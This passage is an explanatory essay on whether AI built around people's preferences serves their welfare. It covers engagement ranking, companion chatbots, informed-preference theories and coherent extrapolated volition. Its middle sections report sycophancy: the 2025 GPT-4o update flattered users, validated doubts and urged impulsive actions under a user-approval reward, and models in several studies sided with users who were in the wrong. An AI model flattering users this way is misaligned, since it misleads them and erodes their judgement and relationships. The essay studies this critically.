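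Critics doubt that the evidential view secures a special place for preferences. Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or the best available. Hersch goes further, arguing that platitudes can equally well support surveys of life satisfaction, reports of how people feel from moment to moment, or figures on health and literacy. When these measures disagree, Hersch argues, the evidential view gives no reason to trust preferences over the others.

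Such disagreements can be large. Hersch cites a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, in which patients' later preferences hardly correlated with how long the procedure had lasted (0.03), and correlated much more with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes, with pain that peaks at 8 and ends at 7, so the average of the two is 7.5. Another is identical for ten minutes and then continues for ten more while the pain fades to 1, which lowers the average of peak and end to 4.5. Patients would tend to prefer the second, although it includes all the pain of the first and more.

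A defender of the evidential view could reply that these patients are poor judges because they misremember how much they suffered. But that assumes that the pain at each moment is what counts, not how the person later regards the whole experience, and the evidential view was meant to avoid that kind of question. Hersch concludes that policy-makers must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being. This seems too strong in general, since he allows that the measures mostly agree and that their agreement can increase confidence in a policy, but it is a fair description of the cases where they disagree.

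On the evidential view, an AI that learns from choices must infer what a person prefers, and then how much that preference shows about what is good for her. Suppose an assistant gives even odds that a seaside holiday or a walking holiday would be better for its user. It also gives even odds that she chooses for her own sake, in which case she always picks the one that is better for her, or to please her family, who are equally likely to want either. If she picks the seaside, the assistant should be 75% confident that the seaside is better for her. If she picks it every year for twenty years, the assistant should still be 75% confident, because both explanations predict that she will keep choosing it. Similarly, the robot that watched its owner choose tea became more confident with each cup that the owner preferred tea, but not that tea was better for the owner.

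More data of the same kind will not help this assistant, but it could ask the user why she chose the seaside or look at where she goes when she travels alone. RLHF has a more basic difficulty. The contractors who trained InstructGPT were mostly rating answers to other people's requests rather than choosing for themselves, so even their careful ratings don't meet the self-interest condition.

The evidential view also gives Maria's assistant little reason to help her carry out her decision to give up surgery. She did not make that decision for her own good, so it is poor evidence of what is good for her, and on this view preferences matter only as evidence. Most people would think the assistant should help her anyway, because the decision is hers to make.

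## Does building AI around what people choose leave them better off?

The cases in the last section show that people can get what they prefer and be no better off, but not how often this happens or how much people lose by it. Companies already build AI products around what people click on, rate highly and come back to, so researchers can compare users' choices with their well-being.

Preference and welfare diverge only if people prefer a version of a product that leaves them worse off than another version would. A harmful side effect is a weaker finding, because the product may still leave people better off on balance. For example, an assistant may give someone exactly the help they wanted but also lead them to miss a chat with a colleague, which they weren't thinking about. The best evidence for either finding comes from randomised trials, which assign people to versions at random. A survey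 of people who chose a product for themselves can show only a correlation, because those people may already have differed from everyone else.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies built products around behaviour long before chatbots became popular. By default, Twitter (now X) showed people the tweets they seemed most likely to like, share or answer. Milli and colleagues audited this ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They collected the first tweets in hundreds of users' ranked timelines and the first tweets the same users would have seen in chronological order, then asked the users questions about each tweet. Since everyone judged tweets from both timelines, differences between people can't explain the results.

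Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but did not prefer the ranked political tweets.

The ranking also changed whose tweets people saw. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times in the first ten tweets of the ranked timelines than in the first ten of the chronological ones, while Reuters' appeared 518 fewer times. Part of Reuters' drop probably comes from the comparison with a chronological timeline, which favours accounts that post all day.

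Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. Users then saw fewer angry and hostile political tweets, but they may also have seen less from the other side. People who think users benefit from hearing opposing views may not consider this an improvement.

The audit found that two measures of preference conflict, since the tweets people react to are not always the ones they say they want. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because nobody followed the users to see whether either timeline made their lives better. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study has since found a similar problem in X's "For You" feed, whose ranking misinterprets outrage.

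### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

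OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on the ratings.

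| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training still clearly favours the honest answer at a weight of 20%, but it starts to favour flattery above 40%, even though neither signal has changed. Several small changes can therefore each look harmless when engineers test them separately.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether a model was ready. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and it trusted them over the testers. This trial was a poor safeguard against the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also like a flattering model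 when they try it.

Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, ChatGPT's users rated answers to their own requests, so their ratings come closer to what the evidential view requires. But few people are good judges of whether they deserve praise, which makes their ratings less reliable when an answer praises them.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't measure whether users were worse off after those few days. The episode is good evidence that training a model on users' approval can make it flatter them, but evidence that flattery harms people has to come from other sources.

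### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this behaviour is in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those authors in 51% of cases.

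Next, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed them felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply, either sycophantic or critical. The effect on feeling in the right was larger, at one and a half to two points. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

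People nonetheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, so they apparently didn't see the sycophantic replies as biased. Telling people that a reply came from a human rather than an AI made them trust it more but didn't change how far it swayed them.

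These are sizeable effects for one short conversation, but the comparison may exaggerate them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference could come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Experiments with political conversations, described by PsyPost, suggest that this does happen. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so.

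Worse judgement also doesn't necessarily make someone's life worse. A person who becomes surer of being right in a real dispute may actually be right, although this is unlikely in the Reddit cases. If they are wrong and don't apologise, the first person to suffer is the one who was owed the apology. The user may later lose a friend, but the experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow the friendship. They show that people prefer advice that worsens their judgement of their own conduct. Such advice plausibly makes them worse off too, but that is still an inference.

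In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots (described in Lee, 2026, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*). One chatbot affirmed their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but with the challenging one they wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more.

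The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one, so most people would have to ask for a challenging assistant. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and people under attack may write at length simply to defend themselves. Hall and Hart's results show a trade-off between enjoyment and mental effort. Whether the effort was worth more to the participants than the enjoyment depends on what one thinks makes a good life.

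*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot and covered a longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters chosen because flattery would be risky, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

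After each conversation, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood and were in a better mood than people with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. That difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic AI group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral AI group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

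They spent no less time with others, but their standard of comparison seems to have changed. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. An AI that agrees with everything may make talking to friends, who don't always understand right away, seem like more effort.

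In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Together, these experiments are the clearest evidence that preference and welfare diverge. People were drawn to the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, and that feeling seems to have lowered their satisfaction with other people. The harm was small, though, and people's general mood was no different with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral or challenging one. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured the choice and the harm in different people, so those who would choose flattery may not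 be the ones it affects most.

The problem is probably easier to fix in the model than in the user. Lee cites a simulation at Georgia Tech in which one instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. But people who can choose an assistant's manner may remove such an instruction, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had already tried the alternatives when they chose the flattering one.

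Training for warmth also has side effects that users do not choose. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. People may like a friendly tone, and even benefit from it, without wanting wrong answers, and a developer could in principle supply the tone without the errors.

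### Wanting and liking

Heathwood's discussion of addiction uses Berridge's distinction between "wanting" something (being driven to seek it) and "liking" it (enjoying it when it comes). The two usually go together, but Berridge found that they depend on partly different brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. Extra dopamine makes animals work harder for a sweet reward but doesn't make them show more signs of pleasure. An addict can become more driven to seek something while enjoying it less.

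People's choices are more direct evidence of what they want than of what they like. If wanting and liking diverge, a product that maximises return visits may give people less and less enjoyment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to an AI that tried to befriend them.

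The researchers first found a direction in the internal activity of Llama, a model with published weights, that corresponded to seeking a relationship. Adding activity in that direction made the model warmer, more humorous and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could therefore set the dose precisely, as in a drug trial. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, and to discussing either personal matters or government policy. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

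After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. Signs of wanting, however, increased. In weekly reports, people's sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking AI, and it rose faster over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points.

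Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their own wanting and liking had risen or fallen.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency, but that figure alone is weak evidence of it. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. Fewer did, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they ordinarily do.

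The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. When the relationship-seeking AI also discussed personal matters, one more person did for every 11. This pattern may not always be dependency, because people can be sad to lose something they still enjoy. On average, people still found the relationship-seeking AI slightly more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one at the end of the study.

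The month of conversations made little measurable difference to people's emotional or social well-being. On a combined score from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups were equal, give or take about 0.05 standard deviations. A second score, combining questionnaires on loneliness and social contact, showed no reliable difference between the groups. The warm AI improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations).

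So people came to want a warm manner that did them no lasting good or harm. This is a problem for the common practice of training on brief comparisons, because someone who rated these models after one conversation would have put the warm ones 11 points ahead, nearly three times their lead at the end of the month. Moderately warm versions attracted people most, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly as warm. Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on short-term preferences helps explain why, but they did not test this.

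### Companions and loneliness

Much of the public worry is about people who use chatbots as friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial for OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but these assignments had no significant effects on loneliness or the other main outcomes.

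People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and to depend on it more. But they chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomised. Lonely people may have had more time or more reason to talk to it.

The same difficulty affects a widely reported survey by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). It covered 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), people who used it for companionship had lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48), and the association was stronger among those who used it heavily or confided in it most. Light use for work, entertainment or curiosity was not associated with lower well-being.

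The survey can't establish that confiding in a machine caused harm, although SmarterArticles presents the result that way. The survey also found that people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot, and they would probably have had lower well-being than other people even without it. Chatbot use could therefore correlate with lower well-being even if it helped them a little, just as hospital patients are less healthy than other people even when the hospital is good.

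The survey is more persuasive as evidence that a developer who relied on users' stated aims would get a very different picture from one who read their conversations. Only 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly more than half described their chatbot with words like friend, companion or partner. Hundreds also shared their chat records, and in more than 80% of those sessions the user was looking for emotional or social support. The people who shared their records may not be typical.

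Two randomised experiments give more direct evidence about cause. In one, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 new university students to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, but did not fall among those who texted the chatbot, according to PsyPost. The chatbot did them no evident harm, but it took up time they could have spent getting to know someone.

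The other experiment, from the economic research network CESifo, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the conversations felt good but could leave people lonelier. This is closer to a true divergence than Li's result, since people enjoyed the same conversations that seem to have harmed them. But with a group this large, researchers can detect effects too small for any one person to notice.

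Other researchers have found benefits, as in *AI companions reduce loneliness*, a 2026 paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. A brief conversation can relieve loneliness even if a month of conversations doesn't, much as the warm AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial improved people's mood for a while.

People's choices also sometimes seem to predict what they will enjoy, at least over a few minutes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human listener, and were then randomly assigned to one of them for five minutes. Those who had chosen the AI rated the conversation better, including on empathy, if they got the AI than if they got the human. The AI had no such advantage among people who had not chosen it.

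The other trials assigned chatbots at random, so their average effects include many people who would never have chosen one. A companion chatbot might therefore do nothing for the average participant but help the people who seek one out. It might equally harm those people most, since they are likely to use it every evening.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Most people use AI assistants for practical tasks rather than for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when such people stopped using them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants'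 ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). They did not work longer hours. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, though only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42.3% reported little or no change and 41.5% reported an improvement.

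Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown slightly, to 0.16. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been true when the experiment ended. But only 442 people answered this later survey.

A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time. Even this result calls for caution, because people knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for a study of their social life may make an effort to see friends, or describe those friends more favorably. The groups also lost people at different rates, with about 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this and got similar estimates, but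 such corrections can use only what the researchers know about the people who left.

The sample also excluded the people who value AI most. Participants had to accept $40 a week for doing without it, so anyone who would have wanted $200 stayed out, and those may be the people whose lives AI improves most. An economist relying on revealed preference would infer that participants valued a week of AI at $40 or less, but would still expect them to lose something by giving it up. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being in either direction.

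This loneliness is a side effect rather than a divergence. The participants wanted help with their work, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT was bad at it. The study measured hours of work, not how much people got done, so it can't show whether the help was worth a little loneliness, though for some people it surely is.

Zhao and colleagues recommend assistants that encourage people to deal with one another, but ratings of answers would give a developer no reason to build one. Suppose a user would get 2 units of benefit from a clear recipe and 1 from a muddled one, but asking an assistant for either replaces a phone call to her mother worth 3 units. Overall, she loses 1 unit with the clear recipe and 2 with the muddled one. She prefers the clear recipe by 1 unit, just as she would if asking the assistant didn't replace the call. A reward model learns only from that difference, so it cannot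 detect a loss that both answers share. Detecting the loss requires comparing having the assistant with not having it.

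## Would informed preferences close the gap?

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his belief explains why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. But Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink it. The man wants gin, and he wants what is in the bottle only because he mistakes it for gin. If someone tells him the truth, he will stop wanting what is in the bottle and look for gin elsewhere.

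An AI that followed the man's choices would pour him the petrol, while one that followed his informed preferences would find him some gin. Many philosophers and economists have therefore revised the preference-satisfaction theory, so that well-being consists in getting what one would prefer if informed. This revision might also help with the chatbots in the last section. The people who picked a flattering AI probably didn't know that three weeks with one would make them slightly less satisfied with other people, and some might have chosen differently if they had.

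### Three ways to correct a preference

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi replaces people's mistaken preferences with the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly believes it works better than drug A. Ron's informed preference is for drug A.

Addiction is a harder test, because addicts often know the facts. Harsanyi relies on the addict's own considered judgement. If the addict has thought it over, decided to stop and asked a doctor for help, his informed preference is to stop, even if he keeps giving in. Most dying patients would, on reflection, keep taking their painkillers. But Freud refused strong ones during his last illness, because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. On Harsanyi's view, nobody else was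 entitled to overrule Freud's judgement of what was best for him.

Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing yet again. This is a separate rule that has little to do with information, since the hand-washer may know that his hands are clean.

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and the desires that survive count as rational. Suppose a woman has avoided the sea since she nearly drowned as a child. If her aversion fades after she repeatedly pictures the shallow bay and the lifeguard, it was not rational by this test. The test ignores what a desire is for, so a man's desire to count blades of grass counts as rational if he still has it afterwards. The result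 may also depend on how the facts are presented, because a photograph of a crash and a table of accident rates can convey the same danger but affect people differently.

A fully informed version of you would have no wish to learn more, but learning may still be good for you as you are. To avoid this problem, Railton, in a 1986 paper on moral realism, treats the informed self as an adviser who says what they would want to want if they were in your actual position. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated without knowing it and would be made worse by milk. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Those facts about Lonnie make clear fluids good for him, and the adviser's verdict reflects them.

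### Why correct preferences at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who believes that preferring something makes it good should trust corrected preferences over actual ones. We replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could never make it wrong. Enoch concludes that correcting preferences makes sense only if they track something good independently of them. Preferences would then be evidence of what is good for a person, as the evidential view holds, rather than what makes it good.

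Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. People who run careful ice-cream tastings have the tasters cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours so that each taster reacts to the ice cream and not to traces of toothpaste. They do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Similarly, someone who has never tasted pineapple, but would love it, may benefit from eating it even though they don't want it now.

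This is a good answer for pineapple, and for anything else that people misjudge because they don't know what it is like. But it only justifies giving people information. It doesn't justify ignoring the hand-washer, who knows exactly what washing is like. The information also can't include the true theory of well-being. As Sarch has pointed out, the informed-preference theory would then stop being illuminating, since the adviser would already need to know what we were hoping to find out. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* concludes, as Enoch might expect, that the reasoning that took Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences leads on to happiness as what ultimately matters.

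### One adviser, many lives

Lonnie-Plus needs to know some physiology, but an adviser who ranks whole lives has to know what each of them would be like to live. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this requirement makes the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati made a related case a year later.

Suppose Nora could enter an enclosed convent or become a touring musician. Her adviser could study both lives from outside, but some things about a life may only be learned by living it. The adviser could live one and then the other, but a nun who remembers ten years of touring wouldn't have the same experience as Nora, who would enter the convent without those memories. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, considers a last option, in which the adviser lives each life with no memory of the others. The adviser then has separate verdicts,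 which may contradict each other.

Suppose Nora the nun rates the convent 6 points above touring, and Nora the musician rates touring 4 points above the convent. If a point is worth the same in both lives, the convent wins by 6 to 4, but if one of the musician's points equals two of the nun's, touring wins by 8 to 6. Nothing determines how much a point is worth in each life, so comparing the two ratings raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's gains with Ben's, even though Nora is one person.

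In a review, Norlin (1995) describes Rosati's example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Readers of Gwern's summary raised a simpler doubt. One compared a day spent reading a good book with a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and easily said which was better. Gwern answered that solving an easy case doesn't prove that one can solve every case, just as seeing that one computer program will obviously stop doesn't mean that one can tell whether any given program will.

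Both points seem right, so the issue is whether a theory of well-being has to rank every pair of lives. Another reader suggested that it doesn't, because two lives may be incomparable if equally well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which to recommend. This resembles Aumann's treatment of incomplete preferences, with informed selves in place of utility functions. An AI could follow this approach by recommending only what every informed version of Nora would choose, but then it could not advise her about the convent, which may be the most important decision of her life.

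### Taking a stranger's advice

Rosati also doubts that people have any reason to listen to such an adviser. For example, a man may freely tell his friends about their faults. His adviser must be able to feel for them to understand how much this hurts them. If the man himself lacks that ability, he may not care what his more sensitive self would want. Norlin compares him to a woman who hates chocolate. The fact that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would order a chocolate pie gives her no reason to order one.

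Railton's adviser can partly avoid this, because his advice is about Lonnie's position and takes Lonnie's tastes into account. An adviser who loves chocolate should still order something else for a person who hates it. Railton admits that giving someone so much knowledge may change the interests we are trying to discover, and he treats this as a measurement problem that calls for caution. In the tactless man's case, though, the change determines the advice, because the adviser recommends tact out of a newly acquired concern for others that the man doesn't have.

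One remedy is to keep the adviser closer to the person. Shemmer, in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), argues that what an adviser can reasonably want for a person is limited by what he could reliably convey to that person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), answers Rosati by counting personal ideals among the things that already move a person. If the tactless man wishes he were kinder, the advice appeals to something the man already cares about.

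But if he has no such wish, facts alone may not produce one. Williams considers a person who needs medicine but does not care about his health, holds no false belief about it, and could not come to care about it by reflecting on his other concerns. Williams says this person has no reason of the relevant kind to take the medicine. He adds that we seldom know all this about anyone, because we usually suspect that at some level the person does want to be well. The same goes for people who have adapted to deprivation. Learning about schools may revive a girl's wish for an education if she still has some curiosity to build on.

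### A more modest theory

Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) does without the all-knowing adviser. He distinguishes the ideal preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers from the informed preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He considers the ideal version untenable and points out that Sobel, Rosati and others aim their objections at it. Someone choosing a flat, for example, can form an informed preference by learning about the rent, the damp and the neighbours, without having lived every possible life.

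Other critics say nobody can work out even these modest preferences, because people choose differently when the same options are presented differently. Fumagalli draws on a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. After setting aside choices based on a demonstrable misunderstanding, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a shopper will pay up to £4 for an umbrella under one description and up to £7 under another. The method counts buying it for £3 as better for her than going without, and going without as better than buying it for £8. It doesn't rank the two options at prices between £4 and £7. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to revise them once they noticed.

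All this answers the objections about the adviser's coherence and authority, mostly by requiring less, and makes a good case that informed preferences can often be found. Someone must still decide how much information is enough, which Fumagalli says may properly vary with the person and the choice.

Fumagalli is less convincing when he claims that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. One of his main arguments is that satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. But if satisfying them were itself welfare, it would not bring a separate payoff. The argument works at least as well for the view that informed preferences are good evidence of welfare. Fumagalli replies that, without a theory of welfare, it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't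 show that welfare consists in satisfying those preferences.

Nor does he try to settle the problem of self-sacrifice, on which he says supporters of the theory can disagree without inconsistency. Maria, the surgeon, already knew what each of her possible lives would be like when she decided to look after her son. More facts would not change her mind, and Maria-Plus would presumably love the boy as well. Sobel notes that philosophers have usually dealt with such cases by counting only some informed desires towards a person's good, but have found it difficult to say which.

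### Coherent extrapolated volition

Harsanyi and Railton were asking what is good for one person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, wanted to know what a superintelligent AI should do for everyone. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in the sense that Yudkowsky calls volition, he wants B. The proposal is for the AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, roughly as follows:

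1. It models people and predicts what they would want if they "knew more", as Fred would want box B.
2. It predicts what they would want if they "thought faster". Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
3. It takes account of how people would like to change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would not count the killing as part of his volition.
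4. It models people growing up together and influencing one another, instead of each deciding alone in a padded cell.
5. It looks for wishes on which these extrapolated people strongly agree. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, it leaves the options open.
6. It asks whether they would want a different procedure altogether. If so, it rewrites itself, or shuts down.

According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, the result would generate the AI's utility function. The AI would still maximise that function, but its programmers would not have chosen it.

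The fifth step differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if one simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would have to feel more than six times as strongly to win, and someone would need a common scale for comparing strength between people.

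He also wants the AI to trust an extrapolation less the further it goes. He calls a volition distant if it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The AI should be more willing to forbid something because of a distant volition than to impose something because of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's volitions turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

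The difficulties start when somebody has to write the first version of the procedure. Yudkowsky jokes that a program could be labelled "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving leaves. To get beyond the first step, the AI must separate Fred's aims from his errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that his behaviour alone cannot show which are which. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI might also read Fred's brain. That would supply more evidence, but the programmers would still have to make assumptions about which parts of the brain represent what Fred wants.

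Different first versions of the process might also lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that programmers who hand the decision to humanity have still made a decision. For the same reason, he doesn't begin by giving each person their own wish. Starting with a collective procedure could still lead to that later, whereas starting with separate individual volitions would leave no way to rewrite the rules between them.

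Checking the result raises Rosati's problem on a larger scale. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and approve or reject it. But he thinks that anyone from 1800 would find something horrifying in the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. To be a useful safeguard without blocking moral progress, the judge would have to approve some futures that shock them and reject others.

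Only the first step depends purely on information. The third depends on people's ideals, which can be bad. Huckleberry Finn wanted to be good, but he had been taught that this meant betraying Jim. Learning more and growing up among better people might correct him, but the procedure assumes that these corrections would outweigh his bad ideals. Yudkowsky was unsure that extrapolation would find "the light in human nature", and wrote that he might scrap the idea the following year. He thought people should not take extrapolation far with one another, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there.

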